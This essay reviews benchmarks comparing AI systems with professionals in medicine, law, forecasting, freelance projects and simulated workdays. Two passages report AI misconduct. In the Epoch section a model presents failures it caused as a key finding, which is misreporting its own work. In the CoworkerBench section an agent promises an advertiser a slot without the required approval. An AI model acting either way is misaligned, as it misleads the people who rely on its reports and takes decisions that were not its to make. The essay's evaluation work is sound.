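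A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. The researchers asked more experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged it usable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so less than 2% of all its work fell into the worst category. An employer would want to know how often professionals make mistakes that serious, but the researchers collected these ratings only for the model.

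OpenAI acknowledges in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that each model gets one attempt, so the test can't show whether it would improve a brief after a client's comments or rework an analysis after noticing an anomaly. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that require a lot of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that practitioners can't fully put into words, and tasks that involve personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. In many of the 44 occupations, the excluded work takes up a large part of the day.

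GDPval has since become less prominent in OpenAI's announcements. *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces a model OpenAI released in 2026, lists results for professional work but no GDPval score. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the listed tests, up from 18.1% for the company's previous model. The table compares models only with one another, so it shows rapid progress but not how a professional would have done.

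### Diagnosis

In GDPval the model receives the relevant files at the start. Microsoft's test of medical diagnosis is more demanding because the AI has to find most of the evidence itself. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, explained why in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, describes the design in detail.

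One test turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exchanges of text messages. A doctor or an AI system first reads two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and antimicrobial drugs haven't helped. The doctor or AI can then ask about the patient's history and physical examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

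A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and answers the requests. It reveals only what a doctor could have learned from that question or test, and it refuses vague requests, so asking for "blood work" isn't enough. In early trials, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" if the published case had no result for a test. The researchers noticed that this reply revealed which lines of inquiry were wrong, so they had the Gatekeeper make up a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case instead. When physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, they flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

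Another language model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. The researchers count a score of four or five as correct, reasoning that the patient's treatment would then stay largely the same. They also estimate the cost of the tests at US prices and add $300 for each visit, which discourages ordering every test available.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another argues against the leading theory, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. The panel made a difference in the case of a patient who drank hand sanitizer while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked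 about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

This study tests a part of professional judgment that most single-task comparisons leave out, which is deciding what evidence to seek. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, the version of the AI reported in *Science* diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly. Physicians got 36% right when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% when they couldn't. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

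For the human baseline in the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. The physicians used the same text interface as the AI. They had no time limit, but were asked to complete as many cases as possible and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The researchers didn't let them look anything up, because the published cases are online. The physicians scored 20% on average, and the best scored 41%.

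Access to references explains only part of the gap. In the Science version, references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, while the AI led physicians without them by 61 points. Specialization is probably more important. The difficult cases come from many branches of medicine, and a primary care doctor would refer many of them to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the AI should be compared with an individual doctor or with a hospital's team of generalists and specialists. The study didn't include such a team, so it shows that the AI outperforms a generalist working alone, which is a lower standard than the care a good hospital provides.

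None of the 304 difficult cases in the 2025 study involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure how often the AI would find a disease that wasn't there. It also left open whether the AI's advantage would disappear on more ordinary cases. The later result on emergency cases suggests that it doesn't, although the physicians' 47% is surprisingly low. This may be because emergency doctors often need to rule out the most dangerous explanations and decide where the patient should go next, which they can do without naming the exact disease. A test that scores only the final diagnosis doesn't measure how well they do this.

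A second study in Science, from spring 2026, also found that AI outperformed physicians, using a simpler design. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, patients' medical profiles and histories. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. This 12-point lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's 33, but the studies used different models, cases and scoring, so the difference doesn't show that AI's advantage is largest in seeking evidence. The o1 test used only text, and The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* reports that the researchers emphasized that clinicians must also pay attention to images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

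### Choosing a treatment

Diagnosis is relatively easy to score, because a published case usually has an established answer. Treatment is harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, and the best choice depends partly on how bad each outcome would be for that patient, as in the earlier biopsy example. Researchers can ask experts to grade treatment plans, but the score then measures how closely the AI agrees with those experts.

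In the MAI-DxO study, neither the doctors nor the AI has to choose a treatment, although a diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to much the same treatment as the actual diagnosis. The study uses a test's estimated cost to represent all its other drawbacks. Nori and colleagues point out that a practical system would also have to consider the test's risk and discomfort and how long the patient can safely wait for the result.

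AI is not necessarily good at diagnosis and bad at treatment. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary of the o1 study for clinicians, concludes that advanced models may now offer high-quality second opinions on both diagnosis and how to manage a patient. It still recommends using them only as an aid until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive for care. The evidence on treatment is therefore harder to interpret, and the claim that doctors are better at it needs evidence too.

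Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will be closer to clinical work. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The system will have to get the facts from people who may be confused, frightened or in pain, instead of from a Gatekeeper that already has the case file.

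### Law

Lawyers are one of GDPval's 44 occupations, and OpenAI recruited them from different practice areas and firms of different sizes. The Vals Legal AI Report, which the testing company Vals AI published in February 2025, is more specialized. It compared commercial legal AI tools with lawyers on tasks such as answering questions about documents, summarizing them and marking up contracts. At least one tool outscored the lawyers on most of the document tasks, including summarizing and extracting data. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts and at research in company filings.

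The contract result may show only that the tools, which are almost two years old, were bad at editing long documents. It isn't clear evidence of human judgment, even though a good markup depends on which points the client is willing to concede. In a follow-up on legal research later in 2025, Vals found that the AI products outscored the lawyers overall. When professionals lead on a task in one year's test, that is weak evidence that machines can't do it.

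Newer models may also be better at the less mechanical parts of legal work. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey says that the model distinguishes documents from established records and points out unsupported assumptions. This is weak evidence, because Harvey sells products built on such models and Grupen was commenting on a supplier's launch. But a test of finished documents would detect such an ability only if one of the files happened to contain an unsupported assumption that mattered.

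### Forecasting and financial analysis

Much of an analyst's work is estimating what will happen. The forecasting platform Metaculus tests this by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that the two teams were statistically tied on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

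Forecasting avoids several problems of the other tests. Forecasters estimate how likely an event is and are later scored against what happened, so the score doesn't depend on a grader's taste. A model also can't have memorized the answer, because the outcome isn't known yet. The tie is therefore particularly good evidence that machines have caught up with professionals at prediction, in the sense that Agrawal and colleagues distinguish from judgment.

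An investment analyst has to choose what to forecast and use the forecast to advise clients. Suppose a bot and an analyst both estimate a 40% chance that a company will miss its sales target. Whether a client should sell the shares also depends on their price, what else the client owns and how large a loss the client can bear. Someone also had to realize that the sales target was worth asking about. On Metaculus, the people who write the questions do that before the bot makes a forecast.

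GDPval covers a different part of financial and investment analysts' work, the reports and spreadsheets they produce. A model could match the professionals on both tests, but neither measures whether it can connect the two tasks, for example by noticing that its own forecast makes the report it is writing pointless.

### Whom the machine has to beat

Critics of these comparisons often look only for ways the test put people at a disadvantage, and some tests did. The physicians in Microsoft's test worked in a text interface that most of them wouldn't use in a clinic, and in the 2025 version they couldn't consult reference books or colleagues. These conditions make the AI's lead larger than it would be if the same doctors worked in their usual surroundings.

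Test conditions can also make people perform better than they would at work. The doctors in the simulation got each result immediately, in clear clinical language, and had no other patients waiting. In GDPval, the human competitor was an accomplished professional who had chosen the task. A typical employee given the same task late on a Friday might do considerably worse. For an employer choosing between AI and that employee, GDPval understates the case for AI.

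A poor setup can also lower a model's score. At first, over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote general instructions telling the model to check its documents and look at images of the pages before submitting them. The instructions eliminated the squares and, together with a few other changes, raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, though the model hadn't become any better at law or accounting. A company using the model for real work would have good reason to fix such problems.

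Researchers have also partly addressed the older complaint that models had seen the answers in training. Nori and colleagues tested MAI-DxO on the 56 most recent cases only after they had finished designing it. The system did about as well on these 56 cases as on the rest, and most of them were published after the models' training data ended. This is a much better safeguard than the simulated bar exam had in 2023.

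The right human baseline depends on the decision someone wants to make. For a large teaching hospital, the relevant baseline is a team that can call in a specialist. For a remote clinic with one family doctor, a generalist who has twelve minutes and no colleague nearby is a fairly realistic baseline. Nori and colleagues suggest that such clinics may have the most to gain. The same score can therefore be strong evidence for using the AI in a remote clinic but weak evidence for using it in a teaching hospital.

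### Technical skill is often no longer the obstacle

Together, these comparisons show that AI now often does the work at least as well as an experienced professional when someone states the goal, supplies the materials or makes them available on request, and asks for a definite output. In the terms Barres and colleagues use, AI has overcome much of the technical difficulty. The tests come from different organizations and use different kinds of scoring, including expert preference, published diagnoses and real events, so a flaw in one wouldn't overturn the result.

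AI can diagnose unusual diseases and draft good briefs, so people who expect professionals to keep their jobs need an argument that doesn't depend on AI failing at these tasks. Economic models of task bundling provide one, but a test that covers only the tasks AI has mastered gives no information about the rest of the job.

The result has exceptions even for well-specified work. In GDPval's launch results, win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Some occupations had low win rates for every model. Models have improved a lot since then, so these weaknesses may be gone, but they are still a reason not to assume that an average across 44 occupations applies to any single occupation.

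### What a single-task test settles in advance

To compare two outputs fairly, test designers have to give both sides the same task. This means making decisions that a professional would otherwise have to make or get from someone else. Which decisions they make varies between tests, as the following table shows.

| What has to be settled | GDPval | MAI-DxO study | Metaculus forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
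| The question | An expert writes the request | Always "What disease does this patient have?" | Metaculus publishes the question |
| The file | Supplied with the request | A short summary, then answers on request | Forecasters look for evidence themselves |
| The authority to act | Not needed, since nobody acts on the work | Every properly specified test goes ahead | Not needed |
| The stopping point | Submission of the work | Chosen by the doctor or AI, but always a diagnosis | The question's closing date |
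| The consequences | A grader's preference | A score and an estimated bill | A score |

It is easy to overlook that a test has already chosen the task. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. If a phone call to the other side would have ended the dispute, even an excellent brief is a waste of money. Graders in OpenAI's GDPval test would still rate the brief highly, because they judge how well it answers the request.

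Whoever assembles the file also decides which documents the model can ignore, by leaving them out. In the MAI-DxO study the AI has to request its evidence, which is an improvement, but the Gatekeeper always gives an answer, making up one that fits the case if necessary. The patient who drank hand sanitizer admitted it when asked directly. A patient in a hospital ward might deny it, and the doctor would then have to decide whether to believe the patient or order the test anyway.

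That decision would also require authority. In the simulation, requesting a scan produces its result, but in a hospital the patient has to agree, the machine has to be free, and an insurer may refuse to pay. Nori and colleagues include availability, authorization and reimbursement among the constraints a practical system would have to handle. An AI that chooses the best test in the simulation could still choose badly in a clinic where the patient would have to wait three weeks for that test.

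Microsoft's design tests whether the AI stops ordering tests once it has enough evidence, because each further test adds to the cost. But the only way to end a case is to name a disease. A family doctor can also send the patient to a specialist, wait two weeks to see what develops, or admit to not knowing. In the simulation, a doctor who recognizes that a case needs a blood specialist gets no more credit than one who is confidently wrong. This probably puts careful generalists at a disadvantage, and the design can't show whether the AI would refer patients when it should.

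Because mistakes on a test have no real consequences, scores can count minor and serious ones the same. In a win rate, a loss for clumsy formatting counts as much as a loss for advising fraud. Two systems that each diagnose 83% of cases correctly could also differ greatly in how dangerous their mistakes are. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields and that their estimates of cost savings leave this out.

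These features don't make the tests unfair, since the human participants get the same help. But a test can show a tie between a professional who can settle such matters and a model that can't, and the result would look the same if the model could settle them just as well.

In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote GDPval requests to be less than half as long on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Newer models may cope better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessors at filling routine gaps from context and asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. However, the experiment did not test professionals on the same short requests. They might also have done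 worse with less information, so the result does not show whether the missing details hurt GPT-5 more than they would hurt professionals.

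## Tests of AI on whole projects and simulated workdays

Professionals rarely receive work as separate requests with the right files attached. Researchers have therefore started to test AI on complete freelance projects, the regular work of one organization, and whole days in a simulated office. AI systems still fail often on these tests. Some failures involve professional judgment, while others come from ordinary problems with files and software.

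### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance work from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, released it in October 2025. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the two organizations collected 550 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240. The work includes architecture, 3D modeling, video animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

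An agent gets the client's brief and files and does the project itself. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Projects get no partial credit, so a draft that would save a freelancer half the work still fails.

When the index appeared, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The organizers had first given Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the rate would have been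 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the others. Scale AI's ranking doesn't include the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since, so the current rate is probably higher.

Part of the rise comes from a better setup rather than better models. In 2025, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. In July 2026, the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. An employer would want a good setup too, so the higher figure is more useful.

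Among the projects that failed at launch, 45.6% were amateurish and 35.7% were incomplete. Some files were corrupt, and in some architecture projects the design of the house changed from one view to the next. By July 2026 the work looked much better but often still fell short. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. In another project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed.

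These failures are mostly technical. The client has already decided what to ask for, and the organizers excluded projects that require direct contact with clients. Barres and colleagues point out that in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the agent works alone and has the relevant materials from the start. The automation rate, whether 15.8% or 90%, therefore wouldn't show whether AI has professional judgment. The index also contains a lot of design and media work and little that resembles a doctor's or lawyer's daily work, which probably explains much of the gap between 15.8% on the index and parity on GDPval.

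### Longer projects aren't harder

If each additional step gives an agent another chance to fail, long projects should have lower success rates than short ones. Researchers who study AI in programming often rely on this pattern and summarize a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can reliably complete. GDPval's launch results also showed lower win rates on longer tasks.

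The Center for AI Safety checked whether models did worse on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index. When it grouped projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly with length. Models still couldn't do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game in real time. They finished other work in minutes that would take a person hours, including some digital art and programming.

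The index mixes many kinds of work, and the differences between them may hide an effect of length within each kind, so a long programming project could still be harder for AI than a short one. But an employer can't assume that AI will take over an occupation's quick tasks first and its long ones later, and a test with longer tasks isn't necessarily closer to measuring a whole job. A forty-hour animation project with a clear brief may require less judgment than a five-minute decision about whether to send a patient home.

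### One organization's own work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on work that employees do, rather than on the finished products that clients usually buy from freelancers. Their test, the Epoch Automation Reports, is a collection of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It expands a colleague's earlier attempt to hand three tasks to AI. Graders check the result against a rubric of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

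In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected every piece of this work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. The 65% doesn't measure how much of the work at Epoch AI could do, or how close it is to doing all of it.

The requirements also differ in importance and difficulty, and the models may have met the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A report like this can have working code, a sensible structure and clear prose, and so meet most of a rubric's requirements, but still mislead anyone who trusts its main finding.

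The labor a 65% draft saves depends on how hard its faults are to find. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If a reviewer needs two hours to find the faults in an AI draft and three to correct them, the draft saves five hours. If the reviewer can find the faults only by repeating the analysis, the draft may save no time.

Once AI reliably meets the full standard for a task, the reviewer has much less to do. Epoch removed a chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Removing solved tasks also holds the average down, so if Epoch keeps doing this, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more and more of the organization's work.

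*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two were about level on Epoch's general index of benchmark results. So models that look equal on standard tests can differ considerably in one employer's work. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the findings that mattered.

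The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended work. This fits the idea that judgment is harder for them than execution. But Epoch is one small research group applying its own standard, and its percentages don't apply to a hospital or a law firm.

### Finding the files and finding the work

Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that tests of economically valuable work use tasks that are too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. Two later studies put agents in simulated workplaces where they had to find more of what they needed themselves.

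In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured what happens when nobody selects the files for an agent. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from disguised historical records donated by a real company. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events at that company, such as assessing a product's shelf life. For each task, each expert also picked the files an agent would need, as benchmark writers usually do. They typically chose about nine, while an employee in the same position could see hundreds, and in some positions 775.

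Three models did each task both with the files the experts had selected and with all the files the employee could see. They met 76.7% of the requirements with the selected files and 68.0% with all the files. The entire drop occurred because the models read the necessary evidence less often when they had to search for it, for 72.8% of the requirements compared with 90.4% with the selected files. Once they had read the evidence they needed, they met about 83% of the requirements in one condition and 84% in the other.

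The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 1 to about 16 percentage points. Switching from one expert's selection of files to the other's also changed the score on a task by 6.6 points on average. In one task, the agents did worse with either expert's selection than with the full set of files, so a professional's choice isn't always the best one.

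In WorkWorlds the agent still receives a request. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) removes the request as well. Its agent reads an employee's simulated mail, chats, calendar and documents, works out what the employee needs to do, and then does it. It has to ignore requests that someone has already answered and work that belongs to colleagues. In one example, an engineer has to recommend one of three versions of an AI model. The version with the best score was trained on more data, and a lab rule allows comparisons only between versions trained on the same data, so the right recommendation is the best of the comparable versions.

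Chen and colleagues at Microsoft ran 17 language models on 120 such tasks. Scores for finding and completing the work ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. The model that was worst at finding work missed half the tasks. The strongest models found most of them and lost points mainly while carrying them out, most often when they had to change records in business software.

The best models noticed most of the work that needed doing, which is evidence against a simple division in which machines execute tasks and people notice them. However, each task had a request or other record somewhere in the employee's workspace, and a correct answer followed from the simulated company's rules. Recognizing a problem that nobody has mentioned would be a harder test, and is closer to what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment.

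### Technical and organizational difficulty

Even an employee who knows what to do may have to wait for an approval, ask a colleague for a missing fact, or keep quiet about something. Barres and colleagues call this organizational difficulty and distinguish it from technical difficulty. The two can vary separately. Solving an engineering problem from a complete specification is hard technically but not organizationally. Giving a routine dose of medication is technically easy, but a nurse must wait for a physician to order the drug and a pharmacist to check it.

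Barres and colleagues drew on decades of organization theory to divide the sources of organizational difficulty into six dimensions. They then looked for these dimensions in 522 AI benchmarks, chosen because they had received attention from industry indices, leading conferences or AI developers. The table illustrates each dimension with a lawyer negotiating a contract and gives the number of benchmarks that claim to include that dimension.

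| Dimension | Example | Benchmarks out of 522 |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | The price clause depends on tax advice, which depends on the price clause | 19 |
| Information structure | Only the sales director knows what the other side heard over lunch | 66 |
| Authority structure | The lawyer can draft a concession, but only the client can agree to it | 27 |
| Temporal structure | The draft has to arrive before the other side's board meets | 34 |
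| Incentive structure | The sales director wants a signature this month, even on poor terms | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | A rival makes a better offer halfway through the talks | 45 |

Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks are presented as covering any of the six dimensions, and about half of those cover just one. Benchmarks that include a dimension often simplify it. They usually represent authority as a written policy or a request for confirmation. Only four require knowledge that colleagues hold, and only two involve tacit knowledge.

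The count has limits. A language model coded the benchmarks from the papers that describe them, so it would miss any feature a paper doesn't mention. Tests with organizational content also exist outside the prominent group. Barres and colleagues examined 523 papers on benchmarks that involve organizations or games, and 77% claimed at least one dimension. The gap in the prominent group is also closing, with a third of those published in 2026 claiming a dimension, compared with one of 49 from before 2023.

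### A day as a coworker

Barres and Barton, who wrote the taxonomy with two researchers at Copenhagen Business School, work at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models. With other Mercor staff, they also built a test around organizational difficulty, described in *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026). The test gives an AI agent a job in a simulated organization for one working day. It includes 100 such days, in 60 occupations from customer service to auditing, with 482 simulated coworkers in total.

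The agent starts with a name, a position and a folder of material a new employee would get, such as a handbook and notes on current work. Its work is waiting in its inbox or arrives through mail, chat and calendar during the day, rather than being handed to it as a task. Language models play the coworkers, who have their own goals and authority and can pressure the agent, withhold information or refuse a request.

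To keep the simulation from becoming too chaotic to measure anything, CoworkerBench has coworkers act only when the agent's actions reach them or when a script calls for it. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, however fast the model is, so a missed deadline reflects poor planning rather than slow computing. A run doesn't count if a scripted event fails to happen as written.

The researchers defined 566 checks across the 100 days, each covering one thing the agent must or must not do. The simulated workplace has to contain the information the agent needs to work out what each check requires. Before using a day, the researchers confirmed that a correct reference run passed every check and that deliberate mistakes caused the right checks to fail. An agent passes a day only if it passes all of that day's checks.

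In one simulated workday, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and the agent has to update the listings, pass on the new schedule and keep the newsroom and control room informed. An advertiser had bought time in that show, but the agent may not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The agent could have learned this rule from the advertiser's contract in its files.

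OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the test, went through this day three times and passed all the checks once. On the other two days, it offered the advertiser a slot without approval. On one of those days, it also told the advertiser when to tune in, then tried to take this back later that afternoon, after the advertiser had already received the promise. The email was easy to write and the schedule was in order, but the agent made a promise that was someone else's to make.

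Other tests also place agents among simulated colleagues. One is ORGWorld, an anonymous submission to a 2027 conference that benchmarks agents as coworkers in realistic companies. According to the survey of related work in *CoworkerBench*, ORGWorld's colleagues have lines written in advance. In several other tests, the colleagues can respond freely but mostly serve as sources of information, which makes them easier to deal with than a colleague who wants something the agent shouldn't agree to.

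### Passing once and passing every time

The television example raises the problem of how to count success when a model does the same task several times and gets different results. Researchers summarize the results with pass@k, the share of tasks the model solves in at least one of *k* runs, and pass^k, the share it solves in all *k*. With more runs, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

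GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of single runs. Over three runs, it passed 84.0% of the days at least once but only 50.0% every time. If each run of each day had the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the two measures would be

pass@3 = 1 − (1 − *p*)³ and pass^3 = *p*³.

With *p* at 0.682, these come to about 97% and 32%. The actual results are much less spread out by luck.

| Result of three runs of the same day | GPT-6.2 Astra | If all runs were equally likely to succeed |
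|---|---|---|
| Passed all three | 50% | 32% |
| Passed one or two | 34% | 65% |
| Failed all three | 16% | 3% |

The failures therefore cluster in particular days. This is partly good news for an employer, because work the agent does well once is likely to go well again. After one successful run, the chance that two more will also succeed is about 73%, compared with 47% if success were spread evenly. But the agent failed three times in a row on 16% of the days, so running it again after a failure would often be useless.

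The 50% doesn't guarantee reliability either. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will pass all three runs about half the time, so some of the days in the top row would probably fail on a fourth or fifth run.

The right measure depends on whether someone inspects the work before it takes effect. A lawyer who asks for three versions of a memo can throw away the two bad ones, so pass@3 is a reasonable guide. Similarly, in the chain model of Demirer and colleagues, a failed attempt only adds the time needed for another check. At the television station, however, the agent's emails arrive as soon as it sends them. Half of the days with mixed results included a failed run in which the agent took an action it should have avoided, and a later successful run wouldn't have undone that action.

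### What the agents got wrong

On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones. Their lowest organizational score was 61.3%, on checks of discretion and fairness, which involve keeping confidences and treating colleagues properly. A common mistake was refusing to reveal a secret in a way that made the answer obvious.

A test of finished output alone would have missed most of the best agents' failures. The three strongest configurations (each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort) failed 305 runs on days that had both kinds of check. They passed every technical check in 79% of those failed runs.

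However, the gap between the two kinds of check doesn't show that organizational work is inherently harder for AI, because the researchers deliberately chose technically easy work and made the organizational side difficult. A test with hard mathematics and friendly colleagues could easily have produced the opposite result.

The strict pass rule, under which one missed check fails the whole day, also makes the agents look less capable than a check-by-check score would. The strongest configurations missed about one check in ten. A day has between five and six checks on average, so they failed four days in ten. The rule resembles the O-ring model, in which one bad task ruins the output. That fits a breach of confidentiality, but a manager might forgive some of the other lapses that fail a day.

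Stronger models also do better on the organizational side. The three strongest configurations passed 89.2% of the organizational checks other than discretion, compared with an average of 76.3%. They passed 74.1% of the checks on discretion and fairness. AI has these abilities to some degree, and the results show no sign of a ceiling.

When nine of the models used more reasoning effort, they failed 30% fewer of the checks on things they had to do, but only 10% fewer of the checks on things they had to avoid. General ability also predicted discretion poorly. Across 15 models, scores on Epoch's index of general capability had a correlation of 0.87 with success on the other checks, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.30 with success on checks of whether they kept confidences. This result rests on 36 checks, and human reviewers and the automated judge agreed on those less often than on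 the rest. The difference was also smaller, and no longer statistically clear, when the researchers left out the models involved in selecting the tasks and the newer versions of two of them. If the result holds, an employer would have to test discretion separately instead of inferring it from a model's general ability.

### Professionals in the same post

The researchers also had 54 professionals take the agent's place for a total of 254 simulated days, some alone and some with an AI assistant. On 27 of the tasks, the researchers graded the professionals with the same checks as the agents. The average agent outscored the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 points on organizational checks other than discretion. On discretion and fairness, its lead was one point, too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort led on every dimension.

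A believer in replacement could reasonably point out that professionals working alone passed 39.6% of the checks and got through only 6.2% of the days without a mistake, while the best agent got through 68.2% of its single runs, at an average cost of $2.28 a run. If agents beat professionals in a test designed to bring out the organizational side of work, it is hard to use the agents' failures there as proof that people are still needed.

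But the human baseline is weak. The professionals were new to the company, and their simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time. An agent could read a long handbook in one 30-second turn, while a person had to skim it as the hours went by. Barres and colleagues therefore treat the human scores as a minimum.

The professionals explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and for 204 of these they said they would, or probably would, have done what the check required in their own job. If that share held for every missed check, people working alone would have passed about 83% of the checks instead of about 40%, which is in the same range as the agents. People tend to be generous about what they would have done, so this is a rough upper estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on familiarity with a workplace. For example, a programming director who has worked with the same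 sales manager for five years doesn't need to look up who approves replacement slots.

The professionals' lead on discretion is the most informative part of the comparison because the rushed conditions affected it less. People can keep a secret without reading a handbook quickly. But the professionals got far less of the other work done, and someone who falls behind and sends few messages has fewer chances to reveal anything, so even this result may overstate their discretion.

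### What a simulated day leaves uncertain

CoworkerBench doesn't estimate how often AI would fail in an ordinary office. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate days, and the researchers kept 100. At least one of four models had failed each of these days at least once during development. An agent that handles most everyday work could still fail half of a collection built this way. The selection may also favor models that weren't among those four.

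The simulated colleagues, played by a language model, may be easier to work with than real ones. They might accept a polite refusal that would annoy a real sales manager, or answer a message that a real colleague would ignore for two days. The researchers replaced the model with two others and found no significant change in the agents' scores. This suggests the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, but all three might simulate colleagues who are easier to work with than real ones.

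The test also lasts only a day, so it can't show whether an agent would build relationships with customers and colleagues or learn from its mistakes. In a real job, an employee who makes an unauthorized promise on Monday may have to face the same customer on Friday, and colleagues will tell more to someone they have learned to trust.

Mercor's role is another reason for some caution. The company recruits experts for AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that new kinds of tests are needed. Its staff argued that existing tests neglect organizational difficulty, wrote the test that measures it, and rated that test against its competitors. But the researchers published the code and all 100 tasks, so others can check whether the standards are reasonable. Devin, Cognition's commercial agent, also had trouble with the same simulated workdays, passing 35% of single runs with one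 of the Claude models.

### When a machine grades the work

Larger tests are expensive to grade. An evaluator of a freelance project has to open 3D models, watch videos and try out software, and a simulated workday produces dozens of messages to check. Having AI grade the work would save money and, if it worked, would suggest that AI could supervise itself, but automated judges have so far scored work too highly.

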